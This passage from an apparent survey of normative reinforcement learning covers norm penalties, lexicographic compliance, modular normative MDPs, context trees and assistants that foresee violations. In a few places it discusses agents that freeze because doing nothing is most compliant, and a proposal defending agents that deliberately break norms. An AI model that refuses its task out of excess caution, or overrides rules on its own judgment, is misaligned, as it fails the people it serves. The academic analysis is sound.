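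The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger, so the more important norm got the smaller penalty. This is probably because the merchant earns its reward at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there. A designer should not read these penalties as measures of importance, because they measure how much extra incentive the agent needs to comply.

In a second test, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attacked it in one, had a contrary-to-duty obligation to surrender its goods. The program set a penalty of 2.9 for entering danger and 67.7 for refusing to surrender. The set-up forced the merchant through the first dangerous area, where it gave up its goods, but it stayed out of the second. It thus obeyed both norms as far as it could.

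The designer can also switch norms on and off without retraining, because each norm has its own Q-function. In a third test, the merchant left the first tree alone and cut wood from the second, after a permission came into force at step 15. But the Q-functions describe what happens if the agent keeps following the policy it learned, so after a larger change to the norms, the resulting policy may not be the best one for them.

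The main drawback is the heavy computation. Computing the two penalties in the first test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, because the number of policies to compare can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### When doing nothing is the most compliant choice

With only the norm against danger, the merchant circled its home until time ran out. The lexicographic Pac-Man in the larger maze stood still at its starting point, where it could not eat a ghost. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk, so under a strict ranking the car never leaves the garage. Likewise, if the hospital robot may wait at the pharmacy, it will stay there to avoid even a one-in-a-million chance of skidding into the ward.

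One remedy is to make the task a norm and rank it high, as with the merchant's deadline. The agent will then accept any risk of violating lower-ranked norms to fulfil it. Another remedy is to let the agent ignore small differences in violations.

Neufeld and colleagues choose the second remedy. They train agents with many combinations of penalties and score the resulting policies by

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average reward}}{\text{highest possible reward}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)} f_i$$

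where $f_i$ is the share of possible violations of norm $i$ that the agent avoids, and $w(i)$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. The base $b$ sets how strict the ranking is. With $b = 10$ and two norms, the important one has a weight of 100 and the other 10. A policy that breaks the important norm 1 percentage point more often loses 1 point, but gains 5 if it breaks the other 50 percentage points less often, so it wins. With $b = 100$, it would lose 100 and gain only 50.

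They tested this with neural networks in a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts. An agent without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. A ban on eating ghosts reduced this to below 0.01, while the average score fell from about 1,490 to between 839 and 869. They then added a higher-ranked duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, missed this duty in under 4 percent of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one the duty requires. However, ranking norms sensibly does not guarantee that an agent will behave well. An agent trained with DQN, another standard algorithm, missed the duty in about 41 percent of games and won only 18 percent.

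In a version that permitted eating blue ghosts, raising $b$ improved compliance with the top norm only slightly and made violations of the lower norm much more frequent. This supports the case against strict rankings. But the agent can again violate norms in exchange for more reward. At $b = 10$, going from the lowest to the highest possible reward counts as much as 1 percentage point of compliance with the top norm. The designer at least sets this trade-off in terms of how often the agent breaks each norm, which is easier to discuss than a raw penalty.

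### Advisers that argue about exceptions

All these designs start from an agreed set of norms and exceptions, but Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO is for settings where stakeholders disagree about the exceptions. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules that turns facts about the situation into arguments for or against applying a norm.

In Alcaraz's main example, a driverless taxi stops on a city road, where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's avatar attacks the norm by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi. The police avatar attacks that argument by arguing that there is a parking space nearby. A program called the judge accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. It accepts the parking argument and rejects the taxi argument, so the norm still applies and the judge reports a violation.

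If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders decides between them. If the ranking does not settle the conflict, the judge treats the norm as not applying. A hospital might prefer the opposite default for infection control.

The agent learns $Q_R$ from its task and $Q_V$ from the judge, then chooses lexicographically. Suppose a customer is waiting near the taxi:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
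|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. The judge checks only the state that results from an action, so it would also report a violation if the taxi had ended up there by accident. The normative supervisor evaluates the action itself, so it would not report a violation in that case.

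After training, the agent no longer needs the avatars, so stakeholders can keep their rules private. During training, a human operator can sometimes override a norm's status, which teaches the agent to respond to such instructions later.

Alcaraz tested the design with a taxi on a 10 by 10 grid, using two stakeholders and three norms that prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. It missed the other two because it could not detect exactly when morning ended, which affected an exception. In a second version, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points, partly by waiting until evening, when an exception let it speed. Alcaraz calls this tactic norm avoidance. In a third version, an operator overrode that exception at random 10 percent of the time,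 and the taxi then obeyed the speed limit. The tests show that the parts work together, but Alcaraz did not compare the design with a simpler supervisor.

This design uses the margin of tolerance discussed earlier, under the name δ-lexicographic selection. The margin also helps because learned values are never exact. Without it, an agent could reject an action with a much higher reward over a difference of 0.001 in estimated violations. Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. In the earlier example with expected violations of 0, 1 and 0.2, a 10 percent margin admits only the first action, and a 20 percent margin also admits the third. The thesis prints the 10 percent threshold as 0.1, which no action could reach, instead of $-0.1$.

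### Four kinds of disobedience

An agent that puts compliance first will obey a norm even when a sensible person would break it. Slavkovik and colleagues, who defend disobedience by intelligent agents, argue that institutions should respond differently depending on the reason. They distinguish four types of intentional violation:

| Type | Example | Reason offered | Attitude to publicity and sanctions |
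|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | None that justifies it | Hides the violation and wants to avoid the sanction |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | A justification | Does not mind who sees it and expects a waiver |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post images that a platform bans, such as breastfeeding, to get the rule changed | Why the rule should change | Acts openly and accepts the sanction |
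| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | None | Acts openly and wants the sanction |

The institution sanctions direct violations and may improve its monitoring. For a justified exception, it records the violation but waives the sanction. It sanctions civil disobedience but passes the protest on to whoever reviews the norms. It also sanctions trolls, and gives them no say in reform. Any violation that does not meet the tests for another type counts as direct.

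Slavkovik and colleagues also describe how an agent could decide whether to disobey. The agent compares options in pairs, totalling how strongly its reasons support one option and how strongly they count against choosing the other. In their example, an activist's reasons support open protest over obedience with a strength of 8, against an opposing force of 3, so protest is acceptable. The reasons against obeying have a force of 5 and the support for obeying is only 4, so protest is also required. An MDP agent has one expected value for each action, so it can rank the options but cannot distinguish "acceptable" from "required". The numbers are illustrative, and the paper reports no experiments.

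### Which kinds an MDP agent can represent

The self-interested agent directly violates a norm whenever the expected sanction is too small to deter it, but a lexicographic agent with accurate estimates never does so if a compliant course of action is available.

Both designs can allow justified exceptions. For the self-interested agent, the designer can include the chance that the hospital waives the fine. With a fine of 20, a detection probability of 0.5 and a 90 percent chance that the hospital accepts the excuse, the expected fine is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 1$, so the robot enters the ward to save 4 steps. It would do the same with a false excuse that the hospital was equally likely to accept.

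For a lexicographic agent, anything that could justify a violation has to be in the norms, as a defeater, an avatar's argument or a higher-ranked duty. If a drug's urgency appears only as a larger delivery reward, the robot will stay out of the closed ward however large the reward is. Emergencies that nobody foresaw will be missing from the norms, which is the strongest argument against putting compliance first in an open environment.

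An MDP can represent part of civil disobedience if the state records whether the norm is in force and open violations can lead to its repeal. Suppose the hospital always detects the robot and fines it 20, but an open violation has a 10 percent chance of leading the hospital to drop the closure for the next 100 deliveries. Going through the ward once then has an expected gain of $4 - 20 + 0.1 \times 100 \times 4 = 24$ over complying. However, this robot violates the norm only to get a shorter route. To protest on principle, it would need a standard for judging the norm itself, which none of these frameworks provides.

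A designer can represent trolling simply by making the sanction a positive reward. Raising the fine then makes violations more attractive to the agent.

An institution that saw only the behaviour could not tell these cases apart, since a taxi may speed because it is late, carrying a patient or showing off. An ordinary MDP agent gives no reasons, so Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure would class its violations as direct. The supervisor's proof or the avatars' arguments could provide a justification. Alcaraz suggests reconnecting the avatars after an accident to help investigators find out what led to it.

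## Planning with many norms

A hospital robot may have dozens of norms about noise, speed, privacy, hygiene and right of way. A planner can put a few norms into one MDP, but with dozens the MDP becomes too large to solve. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues therefore split it into modular normative MDPs (MNMDPs), small MDPs that each contain the task and only the norms active together in a given context.

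### How norms multiply the states

A norm that can switch on and off needs at least one variable in the state, because the plan depends on whether the ward is closed or the night-time noise rule applies. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. With ten positions and $n$ such norms, the robot has $10 \times 2^n$ states, which is 10,240 for ten norms and 10,485,760 for twenty.

The work grows faster still, because in the worst case one sweep of value iteration compares every state with every possible next state for every action, which takes $|S|^2|A|$ operations. With twenty norms, four actions and a billion operations per second, one sweep would take about five days. A program that stores only the possible moves is much faster, but its work still doubles with each norm. Economists have the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model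 with ten variables of ten values each, for which one sweep would take about 32,000 years.

MDPs can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. Textbooks often call them tractable for this reason, but *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) points out that they are only tractable if the designer lists the states one by one. If the designer instead describes the hospital with 20 norm variables, the description is short, but the planner still has to solve an MDP with millions of states.

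Some norms add no states. If the ward is always closed, the designer can attach the sanction to the ward's position and keep the original ten states.

### Three complaints about earlier models

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues made three complaints about the normative MDP in the 2016 article by Fagundes and colleagues:

1. Including the full set of norms makes the number of states explode.
2. Adding or removing a norm requires a costly recalculation of the whole model.
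3. A violation sends the agent to a fixed state, so the agent could go round in a loop and never reach its goal.

The first complaint applies only to norms that can change. In the 2019 thesis, Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the earlier model assumed a fixed set of norms, reasoned about them in advance and kept only the sanctions. He objects that this is unrealistic for a robot that works for years, which is the second complaint.

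The third is weaker because the Bellman equation accounts for forced returns, as the porter example showed. An agent that solves its MDP correctly therefore stays in a loop only if every alternative is worse.

### Solving a small MDP for each set of norms

The modular method does most of its work before the robot starts:

1. The designer builds an MDP for the task alone, called $M_0$, and a program solves it.
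2. The program looks for sets of norms that apply in at least one common state.
3. Within each set, it resolves conflicts by priority and combines the sanctions of the norms it keeps.
4. It adds those sanctions to the task reward.
5. It solves the resulting MDP and stores the policy.

While acting, the robot determines which norms are active in its current state, looks up the policy for that set, and takes the action the policy gives. If no norm is active, it uses the policy for $M_0$.

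The reward for module $i$ is

$$R^i(s,a,s') = R^0(s,a,s') + B^i(s,a,s')$$

where $R^0$ is the task reward and $B^i$ is the combined penalty, which is zero or negative. With a fine of 10 for entering the closed ward, the short route is worth $7 - 10 = -3$ in the closure's module, so the robot takes the long route for 3. When the ward reopens, the robot switches to $M_0$ and takes the short route for 7.

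The formula applies each penalty in full, as if every violation were detected. To include a detection probability, a designer has to multiply the penalty by it. The published algorithm also uses the same states and transitions in every module, although according to the text, sanctions can alter the states that follow. Krishnamoorthy's example is a reckless driver who goes to jail, which creates a new branch of the MDP. To represent jail, the designer would have to add states to the module.

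Each module also treats its norms as permanent. In the earlier example of a delivery due in five steps, staff might reopen the ward after two steps, so the best plan was to wait. A modular robot would have no reason to wait, because the ward never reopens in the module for the closure.

### Which modules the robot needs

Suppose the hospital has three norms. Norm 1 forbids beeping in the east corridor, norm 2 sets a speed limit there, and norm 3 requires robots to give way to stretchers in the lift lobby. Only norms 1 and 2 share any states.

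| Set of norms | Where they apply together | Module |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | $M_0$ |
| 1 | east corridor | $M_1$ |
| 2 | east corridor | $M_2$ |
| 3 | lift lobby | $M_3$ |
| 1 and 2 | east corridor | $M_{1,2}$ |
| 1 and 3 | nowhere | not needed |
| 2 and 3 | nowhere | not needed |
| 1, 2 and 3 | nowhere | not needed |

The robot needs five modules. With ten positions, they have 50 states in total, compared with $10 \times 2^3 = 80$ in the full model. The saving grows quickly with the number of norms. Twenty norms with ten overlapping pairs, and no larger overlaps, need $1 + 20 + 10 = 31$ modules with 310 states in total, compared with more than ten million in the full model.

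Changing a norm also takes less computation. If the hospital adds a second norm for the lift lobby, the program has to solve only two new modules, one for the new norm alone and one for the new norm with norm 3.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, avoid this recalculation by checking norms only when the agent is about to carry out a plan. In their example, a user, Karli, forbids an agent to share her medical records, then allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The later permission is narrower, so it becomes an exception to the ban. Repeating the general ban cancels the exception. The agent can apply each change immediately, but the check only blocks plans, so an obligation to tell Karli's children about her health permits the agent to tell them without giving it a goal to do so.

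The modular method needs far more computation as the number of norms grows, which the small example doesn't show. The published algorithm goes through every subset of the norms to find those that share states. With 20 norms, it checks 1,048,576 subsets to find the 31 it needs, and with 40 it would check about a trillion. A program could avoid most of these checks by starting with pairs and adding norms only to sets that already share a state. This works because if two norms have no state in common, no larger set containing both can share a state.

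Better searching does not help if many norms really overlap. A norm that applies everywhere, such as an emergency rule, can be active alongside every existing set of norms, so it doubles the number of modules from 31 to 62. If all 20 norms apply everywhere, the robot needs 1,048,576 modules of ten states each, which together have as many states as the full model. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the method becomes the full normative MDP if all the norms interact.

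### Loops between policies

The robot can get stuck when it switches between policies that the program calculated separately. Suppose it is in the north lobby, next to the south lobby, and each lobby has its own door to the nurses' station. The robot loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for the delivery. Each lobby also has a norm that applies only there and fines the robot 5 points for using that lobby's door.

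In the north lobby's module, the north door is worth $10 - 1 - 5 = 4$. Going through the south lobby seems to be worth $10 - 2 = 8$, because this module does not contain the fine for the south door. The robot therefore moves south. There it switches to the other module, in which the south door is worth 4 and the north door seems to be worth 8. The robot therefore moves back north, and it can repeat this forever.

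Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have the robot watch for repeated state-action pairs. When it finds a loop, it switches to a combined module with all the norms involved. There, using the nearest door is worth 4 and crossing to the other lobby is worth $4 - 1 = 3$, so the robot uses the nearest door, pays the fine and delivers. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues call this the "second-best action", although it is the best one in the combined module.

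They say that the combined module is already in memory, but their algorithm would not have built it in this case, because the two norms apply in different lobbies and it skips pairs that share no states. The robot would have to solve the combined module when it detects the loop. It may also detect a loop where there is none, because a failed move makes it repeat the same state and action.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues claim that the combined policy guarantees the robot will not fall into the same loop again. This is true if the robot keeps following that policy, the norms do not change, and the delivery is worth the penalties. Without a negative reward for each step, a fine of 20 at both doors would make waiting forever the best policy even in the combined module.

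The guarantee also does not cover norms outside the loop. Suppose there is an east lobby next to the other two, with its own door and its own fine of 5. The combined module for north and south does not contain the east fine, so the robot moves east, expecting to get 8. The east module then sends it back. The robot can detect this new loop and combine all three norms, after which it uses the nearest door. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure whenever new loops occur. If the robot keeps every norm it has added, the process must end, but in the worst case all the norms end up in one MDP. If the robot goes back to the smaller modules after each escape, it can fall into the old loops again.

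*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the problem also arises when an agent adds up the values from several modules, each calculated as if that module alone would control the agent from the next step on. Suppose a robot can make only one of two deliveries, each worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. Making either delivery now is worth 10. Waiting seems to be worth $0.9 \times (10 + 10) = 18$, because each module assumes the robot will make its delivery on the next step. The robot therefore waits forever. In a maze game, a fruit-collecting agent with this discount factor went to the centre and stayed there until a ghost came close. Calculating each module's values for the actions the whole agent will take removes the error, but guarantees the best policy only if every module contains the full state.

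Checking for loops before the robot starts is safer. The planner by Rustagi and colleagues checks whether the goal is reachable from every state. They also measured how often separately calculated policies clashed. Without repairs, the conflict rate was 19.8 percent in the underwater simulation, 34.2 percent in the warehouse simulation and 6.7 percent in the taxi simulation. A real robot in an indoor mock-up of the warehouse also failed to reach its goal without the repair.

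Their repair takes time proportional to $|C|^2|S|^2|A|$, where $|C|$ is the number of contexts. If each of the 31 modules were a context, this would be $31^2 \times 10^2 = 96,100$ operations per action, compared with about $10^{14}$ for one sweep of the full model. But each state must determine its context, so the method would suit norms that depend only on the robot's position. Norms that switch on and off would need variables in the state, which would again greatly increase the number of states.

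### The road example and the random trials

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated road network with four parallel highways, H1 to H4. The state records the agent's position and direction, and the agent receives a reward only at the goal. With direction norms and speed limits, the agent drove fast until it reached H3 and then slowed down. Both kinds of norm apply on H3, so the agent needed a module that combined them. In another test, the agent also obeyed a stop sign. It drove fast and ignored the stop sign when a hospital emergency activated a higher-priority permission to do both.

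With only the direction norms, the agent took a detour. The module for H3 did not contain the direction norm on H2, so the agent headed for H2, then turned back and reached the goal via H3. It broke no norm, but it wasted time because it learned about norms only when it got close to them.

A designer could prevent the detour by making the norm for H2 apply on the roads that lead there. The agent could then plan for it in time, but the norm would overlap with more of the others and require more modules. In the hospital, if the ward closure applies only inside the ward, the robot needs few modules but may walk to a door it should not use. Applying the closure to the whole floor lets the robot plan its route properly but doubles the number of modules. The method therefore works best when the agent can respect each norm without planning far ahead, as with a speed limit.

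To test larger sets of norms, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues ran 50 trials with random transitions, sparse rewards and randomly chosen variables for each norm. They computed the policies with value iteration and with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a method that improves a policy directly. If at most $K$ norms could interact, the modular method's computing time grew roughly as the number of norms to the power $K$. This is consistent with the growth in the number of modules, since 20 norms give 211 sets of at most two and 1,351 sets of at most three. The full model's computing time grew exponentially, and the researchers could not compute that model for more than 20 norms on a machine with 128 GB of memory.

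Adding norms lowered the average reward of both normative policies because the agent had to take longer routes. The modular policy earned somewhat less than the full one, which the researchers attribute to possible looping. A policy that ignored the norms earned much less because of the penalties.

The trials show a large saving when few norms interact, but the norms were random, so they are weak evidence of how many interact in a real hospital. An average reward can also be high even if the agent got stuck for a long time in a few runs. Beyond 20 norms, where the modular method is most useful, the researchers had no full policy to compare it with, so they could not measure how much reward it lost.

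### Context trees

The modular method works only if the robot can identify which norms are active. In the 2019 thesis, Krishnamoorthy adds a context tree, a decision tree that predicts the active norms from what the robot observes. For example, a robot in a hallway first checks for a fire. If there is one, it checks whether its owner is there and, if so, whether the owner is approaching the fire. These checks determine whether it should protect the owner or put out the fire.

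The data came from an online survey by Li, Milani and colleagues, reported in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, with 301 valid responses from the United States and 435 from China. Participants read 15 scenarios about household robots and rated 39 possible actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each action represented one of ten norms, such as safety, privacy or honesty. In one scenario, a robot discovers during dinner that a guest may be allergic to the food. It can interrupt the conversation for safety, tell only the owner out of consideration, or stay silent out of good manners. The researchers varied details such as the severity of the allergy to see how context changed the ratings.

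A program builds the tree by choosing questions that separate high ratings from low ones. It measures the spread of the ratings in a group by

$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(y_j^{(i)} - \bar{y}_j\right)^2$$

where $y_j^{(i)}$ is the rating of norm $j$ in scenario $i$ and $\bar{y}_j$ is the group's average for that norm. Suppose people rate safety at 7 in a kitchen fire and 6 in a hallway fire, but at 2 and 3 in the same rooms without a fire. The average is 4.5 and the spread is 17. Asking about a fire splits the ratings into 7 and 6 on one side and 2 and 3 on the other, which reduces the total spread to 1. Asking about the room leaves it at 17. The program therefore asks about the fire first. In the tree from the survey data, the first question was about danger.

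Each end point of the tree gives a predicted priority for every norm. The robot uses these priorities to resolve conflicts, treats the norms above a threshold as active, and looks up the matching module. The tree also stores predictions at earlier points, so the robot can act on a partial answer if it runs out of time or cannot see something. The tree's questions can cover sequences of events, such as the owner speaking and then a guest.

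If a robot has never seen a guest cooking, it applies the norms for the most similar person in its data, such as the owner. It measures similarity by which people, places and tasks appear together in the scenarios. This is reasonable for kitchen safety but risky for privacy, since a guest should not have the owner's access to everything in the house.

The threshold also mixes up whether a norm applies with how important it is. A rule against noise may apply at night even though people give it a low rating, and the robot would then ignore it.

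Pooling people's ratings can also cause mistakes. When there was an emergency and the owner was in the bathroom, American participants rated entering at once 5.35 and knocking first 4.32, while Chinese participants rated them 4.56 and 4.79. A tree that combined both groups without recording culture would predict about 4.88 for entering and 4.60 for knocking, so a robot in China would enter at once, even though Chinese participants rated knocking higher.

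Krishnamoorthy tested the tree and the modular planner together in Minecraft, a video game in which researchers can build simulated homes. In one scenario, a fire started on a stove as a child entered the kitchen. If the child approached the fire, the robot led the child away first and then came back to put out the fire. Otherwise, it put out the fire first. This shows that the tree and the planner work together in a scripted scene.

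The performance study compared the tree with a table that listed every scenario. Krishnamoorthy generated scenarios from random chains of statements and measured memory use and average search time. The trees were orders of magnitude better on both. Unbalanced trees, in which some branches are much longer than others, needed more memory and time but still did far better than the table. Search is faster because a balanced tree with 1,000 scenarios needs about ten questions, while a table search checks about 500 entries on average. However, a plain table is an easy baseline to beat, and the study did not test how accurately the tree predicts people's ratings in new situations.

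### Learning norms and contexts from demonstrations

The same group later replaced the tree with a neural network. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (2020), Guo, Wang and colleagues use expert demonstrations to learn the reward for each norm and the contexts in which the norm matters. The network scores each norm for the current state and context, and the agent either follows the highest-scoring norm or combines the norms' rewards according to their scores.

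The method reduces computation by keeping the context out of the planner's state. In one test, a robot waiter had to cross a 15 by 15 grid to reach a kitchen, serving guests who wanted something and avoiding the others. Five guests have $2^5 = 32$ combinations of needs, so a single MDP would have $225 \times 32 = 7,200$ states and need about 52 million operations per action in each sweep. Solving six separate MDPs of 225 states, one for the task and one for each guest, takes about 304,000 operations.

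In the experiments, the new method's computing time grew linearly with the number of guests, while that of three standard methods grew exponentially. The fastest of the three, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, was still quicker than the new method for the numbers of guests tested. It also learned to serve five guests, but did worse than the new method at a harder task, in which a supply car had to help a marathon runner at five supply points.

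The saving depends on the assumption that the robot's actions do not affect the context. A robot waiter that brings a guest a drink changes what the guest needs, and a hospital robot that disinfects a closed ward may allow staff to reopen it. A planner that leaves the context out of the state cannot account for how cleaning the ward now would shorten the robot's later deliveries.

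## Foreseeing violations and limiting their harm

An agent can avoid solving an MDP for every combination of norms by predicting what is likely to happen next from its current state and looking for violations only in those futures. Oh and colleagues designed an assistant that does this for a human planner. The assistant cannot choose the person's actions, so it has to notice a coming violation early enough to prevent it or give a warning.

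*An Agent Architecture for Prognostic Reasoning Assistance* (Oh, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2011) requires an assistant to recognise what the user is planning, work out where the user will need help, and plan how to provide it. Oh and colleagues call this approach prognostic normative reasoning. Their example is the peacekeeping operation in which relief convoys need an armed escort in areas 3, 16 and 21. People who plan such convoys have several objectives, little time and unfamiliar rules, so they can easily overlook a norm.

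### Predicting a person's next steps

The assistant treats the user's planning problem as an MDP and has a policy for each goal $g$ that the user might have. Here $\pi_g(s,a)$ is the probability that a user with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. After observing the states and actions $O_t = s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t$, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each goal is:

$$p(g \mid O_t) = \frac{p(O_t \mid g)\, p(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(O_t \mid g')\, p(g')}$$

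$$p(O_t \mid g) = p(s_1)\,\pi_g(s_1,a_1)\,p(s_2 \mid s_1,a_1)\,\pi_g(s_2,a_2) \cdots p(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi_g(s_t,a_t)$$

Oh and colleagues' printed formula omits the last factor, although the observations include the latest action. The starting state and the transition probabilities are the same for every goal, so they cancel out, and only the user's choices affect the result. The policies must give some probability to slightly suboptimal actions. Otherwise, a single odd turn by a driver would permanently rule out the true goal.

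Suppose a convoy is heading for either a refugee camp or a depot, and both are equally likely at first. The driver turns north twice. A driver going to the camp would make each turn with probability 0.9, and a driver going to the depot with probability 0.3. The probability that the convoy is going to the camp is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2}{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{0.405}{0.45} = 0.9$$

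The assistant then samples the user's likely actions under each goal, samples the states to which those actions lead, and repeats this from each new state. The result is a plan-tree. Each node records a number of steps into the future, a predicted state and the probability that the user reaches it. The first level of the tree could come from these numbers:

| Goal | Probability of goal | Area 16 next | Area 15 next | Elsewhere |
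|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Depot | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Combined | | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The probabilities for areas 16 and 15 come from Oh and colleagues' example. To keep the tree small, the program prunes nodes whose probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it would drop the 3 percent chance that the convoy goes elsewhere, even if it might go to area 21, where an unescorted convoy could be attacked. A designer could reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for more severe violations. Pruning also limits how far ahead the assistant can look. If the most likely next state always has a probability of 0.8, even the most likely path falls below the threshold after 14 steps.

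### From a predicted violation to a new task

The assistant checks every remaining node against the norms. It predicts a violation in area 16 because nobody has arranged an escort and the escort variable still has the value "initial".

It then looks for the nearest state that complies with all the norms. The distance between two states is the number of variables with different values. The program searches by trying other values for the variables that the assistant can change. Here it finds two useful values for the escort variable:

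- "granted", which complies fully and gets compliance level 1;
- "alerted", which means that the assistant has warned the user about the escort requirement, and gets compliance level 2.

These become the goals of a new planning problem, which the assistant's planner receives as

$$\langle \textit{initial},\ \{(\textit{granted}, 1),\ (\textit{alerted}, 2)\} \rangle$$

The planner searches for actions, such as requesting an escort and waiting for the answer, that lead from "initial" to one of the goals. As the user proceeds and the situation changes, the assistant updates its predictions and revises its plan.

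The search stops once it has found a set number of compliant states, $m$, so it may miss the best one. Six variables of five values each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, which explains why Oh and colleagues did not make the search exhaustive. But if $m$ is 1 and the program tries "alerted" before "granted", the assistant will choose a warning without considering an escort. The distance measure does not distinguish between the two states, because each differs from the predicted one in a single variable. It also leaves out the time and money needed to reach a state. Delaying the convoy and changing its route counts as two changes, even if that is easier than finding soldiers for an escort.

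The probability of a violation affects pruning but not the later steps, so the assistant responds to a 6 percent chance in the same way as to an 80 percent chance. Suppose that arranging an escort reduces utility by 2 and the harm from an unescorted trip through an unsafe area reduces it by 10. An escort is then worth arranging only if the probability of the trip is above 20 percent. It is worth arranging at 80 percent, even though one escort in five would be unnecessary, but not at 6 percent.

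False alarms also distract a user who is already overloaded. Meneguzzi, Oh and colleagues note in *A cognitive architecture for emergency response* that researchers had studied plan recognition, estimates of a user's workload and assistance extensively, but had seldom combined and evaluated them as complete systems.

### Contrary-to-duty obligations

The duty to warn the user is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only when the convoy is about to violate the escort norm. The relief organisation has the primary duty, and the assistant has the secondary one.

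This case raises the same problem as the hospital's rule that robots must disinfect themselves if they enter the closed ward. If states were simply divided into compliant and violating, either the warning or the escort would be pointless. With two levels of compliance, the assistant can aim for the escort and fall back on the warning.

The 2011 paper describes this fallback in two ways. In the text, the assistant considers remedial actions when the search for compliant states fails, but in the example, the search returns the compliant and remedial states together. The second version is safer, because the assistant may not learn that it cannot get an escort until the army refuses the request, when the convoy is already close to area 16. But the escort variable can have only one value at a time, so the assistant cannot represent having warned the user while a request is pending. Separate variables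 for the escort and the warning would solve this. The paper also does not specify how the planner should choose between an escort that will take six hours and a warning it can give now.

Weights can produce the same order. Neufeld and colleagues point out that Kasenberg and Scheutz do not mention contrary-to-duty obligations, but a designer could add one to Kasenberg and Scheutz's framework as a separate norm. If entering an unsafe area without an escort carries a penalty of 10, and doing so without a warning adds 3, the total penalty is 0 for an escorted trip, 10 for an unescorted trip with a warning and 13 for an unescorted trip without one.

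A warning helps only if the person had overlooked the norm and is willing to follow it. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for AI planners that control agents in physical scenes, gave the planners everyday goals in scenes where an unstated social norm applied. They complied in 24.7 percent of trials without a hint, 43.9 percent with a hint about the category of norm, and 63.8 percent when told the specific rule. For the norm against entering private rooms, compliance rose from 0.7 to 71.3 percent. Many of the violations therefore came from failing to recognise the norm, which a warning can correct, but the planners still violated the norm in more than a third of trials after an explicit reminder. A human convoy commander might respond quite differently to a warning.

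A designer may also want to know in advance what an agent will do after a violation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present a program that checks this for agents that plan with an MDP. In simplified notation, their contrary-to-duty obligations have the form

$$\mathbf{O}A \wedge \neg A \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\bigcirc B$$

If the agent ought to ensure $A$ but $A$ does not happen, it ought to ensure $B$ next. For example, an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full ought to place an order if the cabinet is not full.

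Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested this on a simulated drone carrying hazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeded with probability 0.7; otherwise, the wind pushed the drone in another direction. The drone's primary duty was to reach a checkpoint on its next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slipped north towards a playground instead, its secondary duty was to return to its starting position with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it could try again. To check the secondary duty, they forced the drone north and ran the program from there.

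In this logic, an agent ought to do whatever all its optimal policies guarantee. The drone had a duty to reach the checkpoint because reaching it earned a high reward. The check shows how the drone will behave after a slip, but if the designer chose the wrong rewards, the drone's "obligations" will be wrong too. Flying back towards the start is sensible in this example, but someone still has to decide whether it is the best way to protect the playground.

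### Simulating the agent's own future

An agent can also predict its own violations. *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* (Hübner, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a BDI agent that simulates and checks the whole course of action up to a goal before committing to it. According to the paper, most norm-aware BDI agents check only the next action and some check the next plan, so an agent may travel a long way before it discovers that it cannot continue.

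The simulation keeps track of the norms as well as the environment, because the environment alone may not show whether a norm is active. With the lift ban, for example, a robot in a lift while the fire alarm is silent may or may not be violating the ban, depending on whether someone has given the all-clear. The agent therefore simulates pairs $(s,p)$ of an environment state and a normative state, much like the pairs in a product MDP:

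$$s_{t+1} = e(s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad p_{t+1} = \rho(p_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $e$ gives the next state of the environment, $\rho$ updates the norms, and $a_t$ is the agent's preferred action in $s_t$. The developer's plans list actions for each state in order of preference. In its first simulation, the agent always takes the first action listed, so it computes only one future, in time proportional to that future's length.

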